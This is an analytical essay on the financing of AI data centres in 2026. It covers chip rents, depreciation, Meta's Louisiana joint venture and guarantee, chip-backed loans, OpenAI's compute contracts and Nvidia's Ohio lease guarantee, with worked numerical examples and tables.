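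Anthropic provided nearly a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026) ("Musk on SpaceX's computing rentals"). Anthropic is due to pay $3.1 billion a month from December, once SpaceX has delivered everything in the contract, but the agreement can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Google pays $920 million a month under a contract that runs to June 2029.

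In November, Anthropic executives told analysts that the arrangement would end by mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take the computing capacity back. A few days later he said Anthropic had told him it would very probably stay and wanted to rent far more. SemiAnalysis then reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on a cluster of about 50,000 H200s. The chips were probably xAI's own, since Colossus had about that many in 2025. SpaceX began offering them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23 per cent below the market rent.

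The returned chips are a small part of the deal. At $5 an hour each, 50,000 chips bring in about $180 million a month, or 6 per cent of what Anthropic is due to pay. SpaceX's new asking price is also still high, at nearly two and a half times the H200's early March price of about $2.03 an hour in Tunguz's figures. A customer moving to newer chips would hand back its oldest ones even if it needed more computing overall.

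The price cut on Blackwell chips was also less dramatic than the headlines suggested, because SpaceX had been charging small customers $15 to $15.50 an hour, well above Ornn's B200 and B300 rents at the time. It cut the price to $10 to $12, about what Anthropic and Google were paying. Small customers had paid extra because they couldn't find chips elsewhere, but by late November they no longer had to pay the higher price.

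EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reported a post in which Musk said that only groups of about 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper to rent, while large, tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive. He has billions of dollars a month at stake in people believing this, but it is plausible because training a leading model takes thousands of connected chips, as Chinese owners of small centres found out. He also announced that SpaceX urgently wanted to rent GB300s that were already running. It would use them to run Grok for users, which would free the rest of its newest data centre, Colossus 2, for training. SpaceX was cutting its own rents at the same time, so it is hard to classify as having either too much computing or too little.

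So far, the SpaceX case does not support Cuban's warning. Anthropic and Google paid high rents for computing capacity that one company had built for itself. 2027 will be a better test, because Anthropic can leave then and SpaceX will have far more chips to rent out.

### Do companies write their chips off too slowly?

The investor Michael Burry made the best-known accounting case against the AI boom in November 2025. His argument concerned depreciation, which spreads a chip's price over the years its owner expects to use it. A company that assumes a longer life reports a smaller cost each year and a larger profit. Burry noted that Nvidia brings out new chips every two or three years, yet the hyperscalers had extended the assumed lives of their chips to five or six years. He estimated that the hyperscalers would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

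A single chip shows how much depends on this assumption. In its *Announcement* of a new price index, Hashrate Index gives a median asking price of $68,035 per B300, bought as part of an eight-chip server. If the owner writes the chip off in equal amounts over six years, the cost per hour is

$68,035 ÷ (6 × 8,760 hours) ≈ $1.29

and over three years it is $2.59. Suppose that electricity, space, staff and repairs come to another $1 an hour, and that the chip is always let. The owner then has to charge $2.29 to break even on a six-year life, or $3.59 on a three-year life, before paying any interest.

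In late November a B300 rented for about $10.85, far above both. At that rent the owner would recover the price in a little over nine months:

$68,035 ÷ (($10.85 − $1) × 8,760) ≈ 0.79 years

CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) ("AI's key indicator is not flashing red yet") also gives a payback period of about nine months for cloud companies. Few owners recover their money that quickly, because most chips are on long contracts at lower rents and owners also have to pay for cables, cooling and loans.

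If the rent fell to $3 an hour, about the H100 rate in late November, payback would take 3.9 years. An owner that assumed a six-year life would report a profit of 71 cents an hour, while one that assumed three years would report a loss of 59 cents. The assumption hardly matters at 2026 spot rents, but at ordinary rents it can decide whether a company appears to make money, which is Burry's point.

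Nvidia replied in 2025 that customers wrote its chips off over four to six years because they used them for that long. Rental and resale prices in 2026 mostly supported this. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, some until 2028, when the oldest H100s will be more than five years old. Hashrate Index found sellers asking $30,750 for a refurbished H100, 76 per cent of the price of a new one. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that demand for open models can keep older chips useful for longer than is usually assumed.

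All of this evidence, however, comes from a shortage. Only a year earlier, one-year H100 rents had been 44 per cent below their level of early 2023. Customers will rent a five-year-old chip when they cannot get a new one, but if computing is plentiful they choose the chip that does the most work for the electricity it uses. A glut would therefore lower the rent on every chip and shorten the time before the oldest ones are not worth running. Burry's three-year estimate looks too short for 2026, but it could still turn out to be right for chips that companies bought that year.

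### Busy chips that lose money

Burry also objected that a chip can be in use without being profitable. Zitron has similarly argued that AI developers sell their services for less than they spend on computing. If he is right, a full data centre shows only that someone is willing to cover those losses.

Prices in late 2026 gave this argument more force. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, points out that chip rents rose during the year while token prices fell. Parekh has figures for the period since late August, when B200 rents rose 48 per cent and Anthropic's token prices fell 49 per cent. A company that rented B200s at the going rate and sold tokens at prices that fell as fast as Anthropic's would have needed

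1.48 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2.9

times as many tokens from each chip-hour to cover the same share of its rent. Better software can supply some of that, but 2.9-fold in three months is a lot. Most large developers are partly protected because they signed contracts at older, lower rents.

Customers' total spending matters more than the number of tokens they use. Phillips reports that use had surged but growth in spending had slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the companies using AI most were slowing their spending fastest, because cheap models could now do much of the work. If this continues, developers will depend even more on investors to pay for their chips. High rents are therefore good evidence that data centres were in use in 2026, but not that their users could afford to keep paying.

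### How a shortage can cause a glut

A data centre takes years to plan, connect and build, so companies decide how much to build long before they know what rents they will get. In a shortage they all see the same high rents and order at the same time. Pig farmers and shipowners have gone through similar cycles of shortage and glut for generations.

Suppose there is enough computing capacity for 100 units of work and customers want 120. Ten companies notice the shortage of 20, and each builds 10 units, which is no more than the shortage seems to justify. The new units open two years later, bringing capacity to 200. If demand has grown by 35 per cent a year, it has reached 219 and there is still a shortage. If it has grown by 10 per cent a year, it has reached only 145, and more than a quarter of the capacity is idle.

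Companies scrambled for Nvidia's H100 chips in 2023, and rents then fell for two years as those chips arrived, a mild version of what Cuban warns about. SemiAnalysis saw the same scramble in the spring of 2026, when cloud companies rushed to buy before prices rose further and so pushed them higher.

JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. Computing power would grow faster than shipments, because each new chip does more work than the one before. But CFi.CN notes that data centres may not be able to install the chips as fast as factories can make them. Some could end up in storage for lack of power, and rents would then stay high while the owners of the stored chips lost money.

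Shortages do not always end in a glut. SemiAnalysis argued in the spring that AI tools returned five to ten times what they cost, so rents could rise a long way before customers cut back. A glut would also require total computing capacity, which depends on the number of chips and the work each can do, to grow faster than use, and in 2026 it had not. But a shortage that did lead to a glut would explain how rents could be high in one year and data centres empty two or three years later, an explanation Cuban's forecast lacked in July.

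Long contracts would hide the first stage of a glut. A developer that had promised to rent chips for five years would have to keep paying even if it no longer needed them, so the owner's income would not change. The developer would then try to sublet the chips for whatever it could get, as some startups are already doing, according to brokers cited by The Information. The owner would lose income only if the developer could no longer pay.

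## Meta's Louisiana data centre and its lenders

A long contract protects a data centre's owner only until the tenant is free to leave. At Hyperion, the campus Meta is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana, Meta can leave four years after the rent begins. Lenders still lent $27.3 billion for the site in October 2025 because Meta gave a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up the difference if it leaves and the site is worth less than an agreed sum.

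### How the deal works

Meta had already bought the land and begun building when it moved the site into a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl, the private credit manager Cuban apparently mentioned in July. According to Meta's announcement (2025), the funds took 80 per cent of the venture and Meta kept 20 per cent. The funds initially put in about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid about $3 billion to Meta. The two sides agreed to split development costs of about $27 billion in the same proportions, which makes Meta's share about $5.4 billion. Global Finance's *The New Power Of Private Credit* gives a slightly higher figure for Meta's share, $5.76 billion.

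The $27 billion pays for the buildings and for power, cooling and network equipment, but not for chips. At the prices Jensen Huang gave, a 2-gigawatt campus, about Hyperion's original size, would cost more than $100 billion with its computers. The lenders therefore financed the parts that last for decades, while Meta bears the risk that the chips will age too fast.

Blue Owl's funds borrowed most of their share through a company called Beignet Investor. Beignet is probably the funds' own holding company, since Meta's announcement treats the debt as part of the money Blue Owl raised, though some accounts describe it as jointly owned with Meta. highyieldharry's newsletter *Credit's role in the AI Buildout*, which summarises the rating agency S&P's report on the deal, says Blue Owl added only $2.45 billion of equity to the $27.3 billion of debt. The debt and equity together exceed the funds'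 share of the building costs by about $8 billion. Interest probably explains most of the gap, since Beignet owes about $1.8 billion a year and will receive no rent until 2029.

The bond manager Pimco bought about $18 billion of the debt, according to the Wall Street Journal. Fortune (2025) reported that BlackRock bought more than $3 billion. The bonds pay 6.58 per cent and fall due in stages until 2049. Their price soon rose about 10 per cent, which gave Pimco a paper profit of roughly $1.8 billion.

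Meta could have borrowed more cheaply in its own name. In another newsletter, *Study*, findvalue23 compares the 6.58 per cent on Beignet's debt with 5.44 per cent on one of Meta's own long bonds, and estimates the extra cost at $6.5 billion over the life of the debt. The estimate is too high, because Beignet will repay the debt gradually. With level repayments from 2029, the extra interest comes to about $5 billion. Meta will pay this through its rent, and in return it keeps the debt off its balance sheet and is able to leave.

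### A short lease and a long guarantee

The first leases start in 2029 and last four years. Meta's quarterly report for March 2026 puts the rent for that period at $12.31 billion, or about $3.1 billion a year. Meta can renew for up to 20 years in total, which would cost about $62 billion at the same rent.

First leases on data centres used to run for 10 to 15 years, according to *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026) in the capital markets magazine IFR. Tenants have since asked for as little as four years, because they worry that chips will become obsolete and are unsure AI will be profitable. Meta evidently shares enough of Cuban's doubt about long commitments to pay for the option to leave early.

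Lenders would not normally accept a four-year lease as security for a debt that lasts more than 20. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reported that the guarantee made all the difference and helped to start a bidding war among them. If Meta ends a lease or declines to renew it during the first 16 years, and certain other conditions are met, it owes

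Meta's payment = guaranteed sum − value of the site at that time

or nothing if the site is worth more than the guaranteed sum. That sum starts at about $28 billion and declines over time. The guarantee can stop after 16 years because only one four-year lease then remains, and if Meta takes it, the rent will last until the debt falls due in 2049.

Meta also carries much of the construction risk. It pays for cost overruns beyond 105 per cent of the budget, owes full rent even if the campus opens late, and cannot end the leases during construction. Its promise to cover overruns excludes events outside anyone's control, such as a natural disaster.

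### If Meta leaves in 2033

If Meta left when the first leases end in 2033, the site could be worth 40 per cent of its cost, for example if the best rent available from a new tenant were 60 per cent lower than expected.

The $27 billion cost, Meta's $5.4 billion share of it and the funds' $2.45 billion of equity come from the deal or follow from its terms. The other figures are assumptions:

- The site is worth $10.8 billion.
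- Beignet still owes $24 billion, about what would remain after four years of level repayments.
- The guaranteed sum has declined to $25 billion. Neither Meta's announcement nor its quarterly report gives the figure for 2033, but highyieldharry says the guarantee should always exceed the remaining debt.
- Meta meets the guarantee in full, and the lenders are first in line for the money.

Meta then pays $14.2 billion, the difference between the guaranteed $25 billion and the $10.8 billion from the sale of the site. The lenders take $24 billion of the combined $25 billion, and the owners split the remaining $1 billion 80 to 20. The table also shows what happens if the guaranteed sum has fallen faster than the debt, to $20 billion, or if the guarantee pays nothing. Losses are in billions of dollars.

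| Who loses | Guaranteed sum of $25bn | Guaranteed sum of $20bn | No guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, payment to the venture | 14.2 | 9.2 | 0 |
| Meta, its share of the site | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Investors in Blue Owl's funds | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Lenders | 0 | 4.0 | 13.2 |
| Total | 21.1 | 21.1 | 21.1 |

In the first case Meta bears 92 per cent of the loss. The funds' investors lose two-thirds of their equity, though they may have received some of the rent by then. The lenders lose nothing, and would lose nothing even if the site were worthless, because Meta would then pay the full $25 billion. Cuban expected private funds to lose the most. At Hyperion they hold the riskiest position, but they put in so little of their own money that most of the loss falls on Meta's shareholders.

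Meta could afford the $14.2 billion payment, which is a little more than half of the $26.8 billion it earned in the first quarter of 2026. If Meta had no use for the campus, leaving might even be cheaper than staying, because the payment would release it from another 16 years of rent, about $49 billion at the initial rate.

The lenders' main risk is therefore that the guarantee fails, either because one of its conditions is not met or because Meta is in financial trouble. Meta would be most likely to leave during a glut, when other data centres would also be losing value and Meta might owe money on several at once. At the end of March 2026, Meta had $183 billion of leases that had not yet begun and $238 billion of other commitments it could not cancel.

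### Moody's and S&P disagree

S&P rated Beignet's bonds A+, one notch below Meta's own. The Information reported that S&P's analysts considered the project itself fairly risky but thought Meta's backing reduced the risk. Yet S&P did not count the guarantee as Meta's debt. It explained that an outside appraiser had valued the site well above the guaranteed sum, so Meta would probably owe nothing.

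Both judgements are reasonable as long as the appraisal is right. But the guaranteed sum starts at $28 billion, slightly more than the site costs to build, so the appraiser must expect the finished data centre to be worth much more than that. This is plausible during a shortage, when buyers pay extra for a site with power. In the glut Cuban describes, the site would be worth less, and Meta would have to pay the lenders under the guarantee.

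Moody's, S&P's main rival, did not rate the bonds. In February 2026 it criticised such deals in general, and one of its analysts told IFR that the accounting was "not in line with the expected economics of this transaction". Under American accounting rules, a tenant has to count a lease renewal only when it is "reasonably certain", and a guarantee only when payment is "probable". Moody's calculated that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had doubled their combined lease commitments to $969 billion in 2025, with more than two-thirds not yet on their balance sheets.

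Meta keeps the Hyperion venture off its balance sheet, saying it does not control the most important decision, which is how to re-let or sell the campus. Its auditor, EY, approved this treatment but called it "especially challenging" to assess, according to IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026). Meta disclosed in a footnote that its maximum possible loss was $45.99 billion in March 2026, including the first four years' rent, the guarantee and its own investment.

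### A bigger campus and a second deal

In July 2026 Meta announced that it would expand Hyperion to 5 gigawatts. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center*, reports that this raised the budget from $10 billion to $50 billion. But the $10 billion figure dated from 2024, and the venture had already committed $27 billion by late 2025. 李, in *Meta再砸400亿美元，加码路易斯安那州数据中心* ("Meta puts another $40 billion into its Louisiana data centre"), gives 2036 as the expected completion date, three years after Meta could first leave the original buildings.

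Two weeks later Meta used the same structure for a one-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas. Meta (2026) announced that funds managed by BlackRock would own 80 per cent of the $14 billion project and borrow $12.5 billion. Meta again took four-year leases and gave a guarantee, this time starting at about $13 billion. The two guarantees together start at about $41 billion. By then the companies that hold Meta's sites also faced "visibly higher borrowing costs", according to the trade publication Capacity.

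### Withdrawals from Blue Owl

The refunds Cuban mentioned probably came from Blue Owl's funds for individual investors. In February 2026 Blue Owl ended regular quarterly withdrawals from one of them, Blue Owl Capital Corporation II, and sold loans to return money to investors in instalments.

A fund of this kind makes loans that last several years but lets investors withdraw some of their money every few months. Many funds cap withdrawals at 5 per cent of their assets every three months. If investors ask to withdraw 20 per cent, each gets a quarter of what they asked for, and some ask for more next time because they expect to be cut back again. The fund can sell loans to raise cash, but the good ones sell most easily, so the investors who stay may be left with the worst.

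That fund lent mainly to mid-sized companies, not to data centres, so its troubles are not evidence that AI projects are failing. Its investors also cannot pull money out of Hyperion, because Beignet's bondholders must wait for repayment or sell their bonds to someone else. Withdrawals can still make new projects harder to finance if they leave managers like Blue Owl with less to invest. In late 2025 Blue Owl dropped out of talks to back a data centre in Michigan that Oracle planned to rent. Some investors thought this showed doubt about Oracle, but Oracle said it had found a partner with better terms.

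Much of the money in private credit, and much of what Pimco and BlackRock invest, belongs to insurers, pension funds and individual savers. Losses would therefore reach ordinary people, but usually in small amounts. Pimco manages around $2 trillion, so even if its Hyperion bonds became worthless, its clients would lose less than 1 per cent on average. Cuban's view that most Americans would be little affected is reasonable if a single project fails, but weaker if many fail together, because the same insurers and pension funds may have lent to several of them.

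### Strong tenants and weak ones

Lenders say they rely on the tenant rather than the building's future price. Clifford Chance (2026), a law firm that advised on Hyperion, describes the safest kind of deal as one in which a highly rated hyperscaler leases the whole campus and guarantees the rent. The bond is then about as safe as the tenant's own debt. The numerical example supports this, since the lenders lost nothing even when the site's value fell by 60 per cent.

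The same argument is less reassuring when the tenant is financially weaker. The Michigan project went ahead with other backers, including the private equity firm Blackstone, and sold $14 billion of notes. KBRA (2026), a smaller rating agency, reported that Oracle had leased the entire campus and that its parent company guaranteed the rent. KBRA rated the notes BBB, near the bottom of the range that cautious investors accept. S&P has since cut Oracle's rating to BBB−, one notch above "junk". A glut that emptied the campus would probably hurt Oracle too, so the guarantee could lose value at the same time as the building.

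A strong tenant may not be enough to reassure lenders if the developer is weak and still has to finish the building. In September 2026, CleanSpark, which is developing a data centre for Meta, had to offer investors large concessions to borrow, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*.

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University and an authority on valuing companies, has criticised lenders to the AI boom. The basic objection is that a shareholder can make up for several failures with one great success, while a lender never earns more than the agreed interest, so lending makes sense only where failure is unlikely or the collateral is good.

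### Lending against chips

Chips are much worse security for a loan than buildings because they lose value faster. In October 2025 xAI arranged for a separate company to borrow $12.5 billion, buy Nvidia chips and lease them to xAI for five years. The lenders had a claim on the chips but not on xAI's other assets, and they charged about 12 per cent, nearly twice Beignet's rate.

Lenders have reportedly since cut the amount they will lend from 80 per cent of the chips' value to 50 per cent. Suppose a company buys chips for $100 million, and both their value and the loan fall by a fifth of the original amount each year. After two years the chips should be worth $60 million. If a glut halves that to $30 million and the company stops paying, a lender that advanced $80 million is still owed $48 million, which is $18 million more than the chips are worth. If it had advanced $50 million, it would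 be owed $30 million, the same as the chips' value.

| Original loan | Still owed after two years | Value of the chips | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 million | $48 million | $30 million | $18 million |
| $50 million | $30 million | $30 million | None |

The smaller loan protects the lender, but the company has to provide $50 million of its own money instead of $20 million. Small cloud companies often cannot raise that much, so stricter lending could slow construction and make a glut less likely. Stricter lending could also bankrupt companies that were counting on a new loan to repay an old one.

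### How much AI companies are borrowing

Borrowing for AI is hard to add up because it is spread across public bonds, private loans and leases, and companies rarely say what each dollar is for. Technology companies sold nearly $200 billion of highly rated public bonds in 2025, according to the bank MUFG. That total excludes private deals such as Hyperion. By the end of 2025, Oracle, Meta, xAI and CoreWeave had put about $120 billion of data centre debt into separate companies.

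In 2026, Meta, Alphabet and the projects in El Paso and Michigan raised more than $100 billion in just six deals.

| Borrower | Month | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, in several currencies | February | $31.5 billion |
| Meta | April | $25 billion |
| Michigan campus, rented by Oracle | May | $14 billion |
| El Paso campus, rented by Meta | July | $12.5 billion |
| Meta, in dollars | November | $15 billion |
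| Meta, in euros | November | €9 billion |

Alphabet's 50-year bond bears out Calacanis's remark, but it was not typical. Alphabet sold a 100-year sterling bond in February 2026, while Meta has kept to shorter terms. The longest bond in Meta's November dollar sale, which Reuters' *Meta raises $15 billion in five-part US bond sale* (2026) linked to its AI expansion, falls due in 2056. The longest bond in its euro sale runs for 39 years, according to Rijo's *Meta borrows €9bn in euros, at up to 6.4% until 2065* (2026). No chip will last that long, so buyers are relying on Meta still being profitable decades from now.

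Investors have begun to charge Meta more to borrow. In November it had to pay 2.2 percentage points more than the US government on its 30-year dollar bond, according to 金融界's *Meta拟发行150亿美元跨境债 认购订单达发行规模3.9倍* (2026) ("Meta plans $15 billion bond sale"). That gap was nearly 0.9 points wider than in April, an increase that adds about $9 million a year to the cost of each $1 billion borrowed. Orders reached 3.9 times the amount on sale, about the same as in April, but only because Meta offered a higher return.

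Meta bears that increase, rather than households. The wider rise in interest rates that worried Cuban in October depends more on the government, which still borrows far more than technology companies. Its deficit in fiscal year 2025 was about $1.8 trillion, nine times what those companies raised in highly rated bonds that year. AI borrowing may push up interest rates for everyone, but on these figures it is unlikely to be the main cause. It could become a larger one if hyperscalers and specialist AI cloud companies invest nearly $4.5 trillion over the next three years, as Bloomberg's analysts expect.

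## Nvidia's guarantees and OpenAI's contracts

Meta could pay its Louisiana guarantee out of a few months' profit, but OpenAI has promised to rent far more computing capacity than its revenue can yet cover. If that revenue falls short, Oracle, SoftBank and several smaller companies could all be left with data centres intended for OpenAI. Lenders wanted a financially stronger company to back OpenAI's promises, and in August 2026 Nvidia agreed to back part of them, up to $105 billion, at a new campus in Ohio.

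### What OpenAI has promised to pay

The Wall Street Journal reported the Oracle figure below. The others come from company announcements.

| Supplier | Commitment | Period | Date of news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $300 billion | About five years from 2027 | September 2025 |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | Not disclosed | October 2025 |
| Amazon | $138 billion | Seven to eight years | November 2025 and February 2026 |
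| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion | Several years | September 2025 |
| SB Energy, Texas | 1.2 gigawatts, rent not disclosed | Not disclosed | January 2026 |
| SB Energy, Ohio | 8 gigawatts, rent not disclosed | 20 years, from 2028 | August 2026 |

The four contracts with a price add up to about $710 billion. The Oracle contract alone averages $5 billion a month. OpenAI's revenue was about $13 billion in 2025 and about $2 billion a month by March 2026.

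Suppose OpenAI owes its suppliers $100 billion one year but gets only $70 billion from customers and investors. If it pays each supplier 70 per cent of what it owes, a supplier that spends 85 cents of every expected dollar on chips, rent and interest goes from a 15-cent profit to a 15-cent loss. Each supplier borrowed separately on the assumption that OpenAI would pay in full, so a single shortfall hurts all of them.

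Little is public about how OpenAI could cancel its contracts. CoreWeave describes its own contracts as take-or-pay, meaning that a customer must pay even for chips it does not use. That gives CoreWeave a legal claim to the money, but the claim is worth much less if the customer is insolvent.

OpenAI appears to have scaled back its spending plans, which are easier to change than contracts. Sam Altman, its chief executive, spoke in late 2025 of about $1.4 trillion of commitments over eight years. In February 2026 the company told investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, but the apparent reduction fits Cuban's prediction in April that much of the money would never be spent.

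### Zitron's case about Oracle and SoftBank

Ed Zitron has argued since 2025 that Oracle and SoftBank have staked their futures on OpenAI, which he thinks cannot afford what it has ordered. Oracle is in the weaker position. It rents buildings from developers, fills them with chips and sells the computing to OpenAI. In late 2025 Oracle disclosed that its new data centre leases mostly ran for 15 to 19 years, while OpenAI's contract lasts about five. Even if OpenAI pays every bill, Oracle will need a renewal or other customers for the ten years or more that follow.

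SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, has invested or promised more than $60 billion in OpenAI, partly with borrowed money. It is also a major shareholder in SB Energy, OpenAI's landlord in Texas and Ohio. A failure at OpenAI would reduce both the value of SoftBank's stake in OpenAI and SB Energy's rental income.

OpenAI accounted for about 45 per cent of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders in January 2026. Microsoft is less exposed than that suggests, because it has other customers waiting and large profits to absorb a loss.

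The usual answer to Zitron is that other customers would rent the computing capacity OpenAI gave up, and so far they have. In March 2026 Oracle and OpenAI reportedly dropped a planned expansion of their campus in Abilene, Texas, and Microsoft soon agreed to rent the site. The high chip rents of 2026 also support this answer. But Microsoft took the site during a shortage, and the expansion was a small part of what OpenAI has ordered. The answer would be much weaker if OpenAI gave up several sites in the same year.

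### The campus in Ohio

PORTS-Pike is a planned data centre campus on and around a closed uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, southern Ohio. Nvidia (2026) announced on 17 August that SB Energy would build, own and operate it, and that OpenAI would be the customer for all 8 gigawatts. That figure counts only the power that reaches the computers. SB Energy and SoftBank are to build at least 10 gigawatts of generation to supply the campus. The phases run from 2028 to 2032, according to *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

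Jensen Huang told analysts in August that a gigawatt of data centre now cost about $60 billion, of which Nvidia's products made up about $40 billion. At those prices the whole campus would cost $480 billion, two-thirds of it for chips and other Nvidia equipment. SB Energy had not settled how to pay for its part. RTHK (2026) reported that the money might come from a public sale of SB Energy shares, from SoftBank, and from project loans and bonds.

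The guarantee was originally going to be larger. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 27 July that Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee for the campus and another $350 billion of financing for its chips. AI shares fell in late July after reports of the plan. *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) linked the smaller final sum to worries about artificial demand for chips.

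About four-fifths of the cut comes from covering only about half the campus. The signed deal covers the first 4.25 gigawatts, and $250 billion spread evenly over all 8 gigawatts would put about $133 billion on that part. The protection per gigawatt fell by a fifth, from about $31 billion to $25 billion. Nvidia has an option to support the other 3.75 gigawatts later, which would raise the total. Until it does, the second half of the campus depends on OpenAI's own credit.

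### When Nvidia has to pay

On the day Nvidia signed the deal, State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) described it as a promise to cover the tenant's payments. The same day, Dina's *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (2026) instead described it as a promise about the site's value, like the one Meta made in Louisiana.

Dina's account is closer to how a claim would work. Nvidia owes nothing unless OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent. If either happens, SB Energy must try to find a new tenant at the same rent and, if that fails, try to sell. According to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center*, the contract sets a guaranteed minimum value, made up of data centre, power and transmission costs. Nvidia owes whatever part of that sum SB Energy cannot recover.

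Rent still matters, because the costs in the guaranteed value are ones that OpenAI's rent and power payments would otherwise cover. Nvidia's quarterly report to July 2026 accordingly describes the guarantees as limited to "defined portions of lease and power payments". It adds three terms that matter a great deal to lenders:

- Each guarantee generally starts only when the lease on that phase starts, and Nvidia expects the first of the nine phases in its fiscal year 2029, which begins in early 2028.
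- The sum guaranteed for each phase should shrink over its 20-year lease.
- The guarantees end early if OpenAI earns a "satisfactory credit rating".

Because the guarantees start late, they would generally not yet be in force if OpenAI failed in 2027, with the first buildings half finished. Construction lenders would have to rely on SB Energy and its owners. Meta took on much more of that risk in Louisiana.

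OpenAI has also agreed to repay anything that Nvidia pays out. This gives Nvidia limited protection, because OpenAI would have just failed to pay its rent and might not be able to repay Nvidia.

### A default, from the tenant to Nvidia's shareholders

Suppose OpenAI stops paying in the mid-2030s, after the first 4.25 gigawatts have opened. This example assumes that the guaranteed minimum value has fallen to $90 billion by then and that SB Energy owes its lenders $80 billion. The prices the site fetches are also assumptions. In the first column, OpenAI has lost its customers to rivals, who need somewhere to run their models. In the other two columns, the whole industry has too much computing capacity. Sums are in billions of dollars.

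| | OpenAI loses to rivals | Glut | Glut after the guarantee has ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB Energy recovers from a new tenant or buyer | 90 | 40 | 40 |
| Nvidia pays | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Lenders lose | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Left for SB Energy's owners | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Nvidia has in effect sold insurance against a glut. If OpenAI fails while computing is scarce, the site finds another tenant and Nvidia owes little or nothing. Nvidia owes a lot only if there are few other tenants, which is also when companies would buy fewer of its chips. Universal Asset Owners' *UAO Daily Brief* (2026) makes the same objection, that "the guarantor's own revenue depends on the tenant it is guaranteeing".

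The last column shows the worst case for lenders. OpenAI might earn a good credit rating in a boom, which would release Nvidia from its guarantee, and then run into trouble some years later.

Finding a new tenant could be difficult even in a fairly healthy market, because the site is so large. Nvidia expected all the specialist AI cloud companies, such as CoreWeave, to have a combined capacity of about 8 gigawatts at the end of 2026. The first part of the Ohio campus is more than half of that. The site must also host only Nvidia equipment, with limited exceptions. If that rule still applied after OpenAI's lease ended, it would put off Google and Amazon, which design their own AI chips.

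Nvidia could afford the $50 billion payment, having made a net profit of $65.3 billion in the quarter to October 2026. If a glut halved its sales and nothing else changed, quarterly profit would fall to about $28 billion. Shareholders would lose $37 billion of profit every quarter, which would exceed the guarantee payment within six months. If Nvidia recovered 36 cents on the dollar from OpenAI, as WorldCom's bondholders did from WorldCom, the guarantee would cost it $32 billion.

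Nvidia's orders to its own suppliers are a larger worry. Its commitments for memory, manufacturing and other supplies rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, with nearly all of it due by early 2029. Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of these orders, but in a glut it might have to pay for parts nobody wanted. By November its combined commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

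More efficient AI would not set off this chain of events on its own, because OpenAI would still owe the rent. Cuban's empty data centre could stand in Ohio for years without costing Nvidia or the lenders anything. The lenders would be in trouble only if OpenAI's income also fell, for example because cheap rivals took its customers or prices fell faster than use grew.

### What Nvidia gets in return

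In Ohio, Nvidia would earn money from chip sales and from any return on its $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy. At $40 billion a gigawatt, filling the first 4.25 gigawatts once would bring in $170 billion. Nvidia expects to keep about 72 per cent of its revenue after the cost of making its products, which would be about $120 billion on these sales. That is more than it could owe under the guarantee, and Nvidia hopes to sell replacement chips several times over 20 years. If someone pays for the chips, the deal is good for Nvidia on these figures.

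The guarantee does not cover that cost. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Colette Kress, its finance chief, said AI developers were growing faster than their credit could support. Nvidia had therefore formed partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors. At Huang's price, $500 billion would build and equip about 8 gigawatts. Investors like those who already own Hyperion's bonds would bear much of the risk.

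Nvidia uses a different arrangement for smaller cloud companies. Lenders usually want one reliable customer under contract for a whole data centre, but a small cloud company would prefer to keep some capacity for many customers at higher prices. Nvidia promises to pay for part of the capacity if nobody else does, and takes a share of the revenue above the amount it guarantees.

For example, Nvidia might guarantee a company $600 million a year in rental income and take 20 per cent of anything above that. If the company earned $1 billion from rentals, Nvidia would receive $80 million. If it earned $400 million, Nvidia would pay it $200 million and could use the spare chips for its own research. Kress said Nvidia would be "paid twice", once for the chips and again from the rent. In a glut, Nvidia would sell fewer chips and also have to pay for computing it did not need.

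### How much Nvidia has promised

After signing the Ohio deal, Nvidia said it could owe up to $108.5 billion under its guarantees. Of that, $105 billion was for Ohio and $3.5 billion was for leases signed by smaller cloud companies, which had set aside $712 million to cover part of any loss.

By 25 October the maximum had risen to $118 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). The increase may come from credit support for another AI developer, which Kress had said in August would cover nearly 2 gigawatts. Nvidia had made no guarantee payments by then, but the Ohio leases had not begun, so this is weak evidence that the guarantees are safe.

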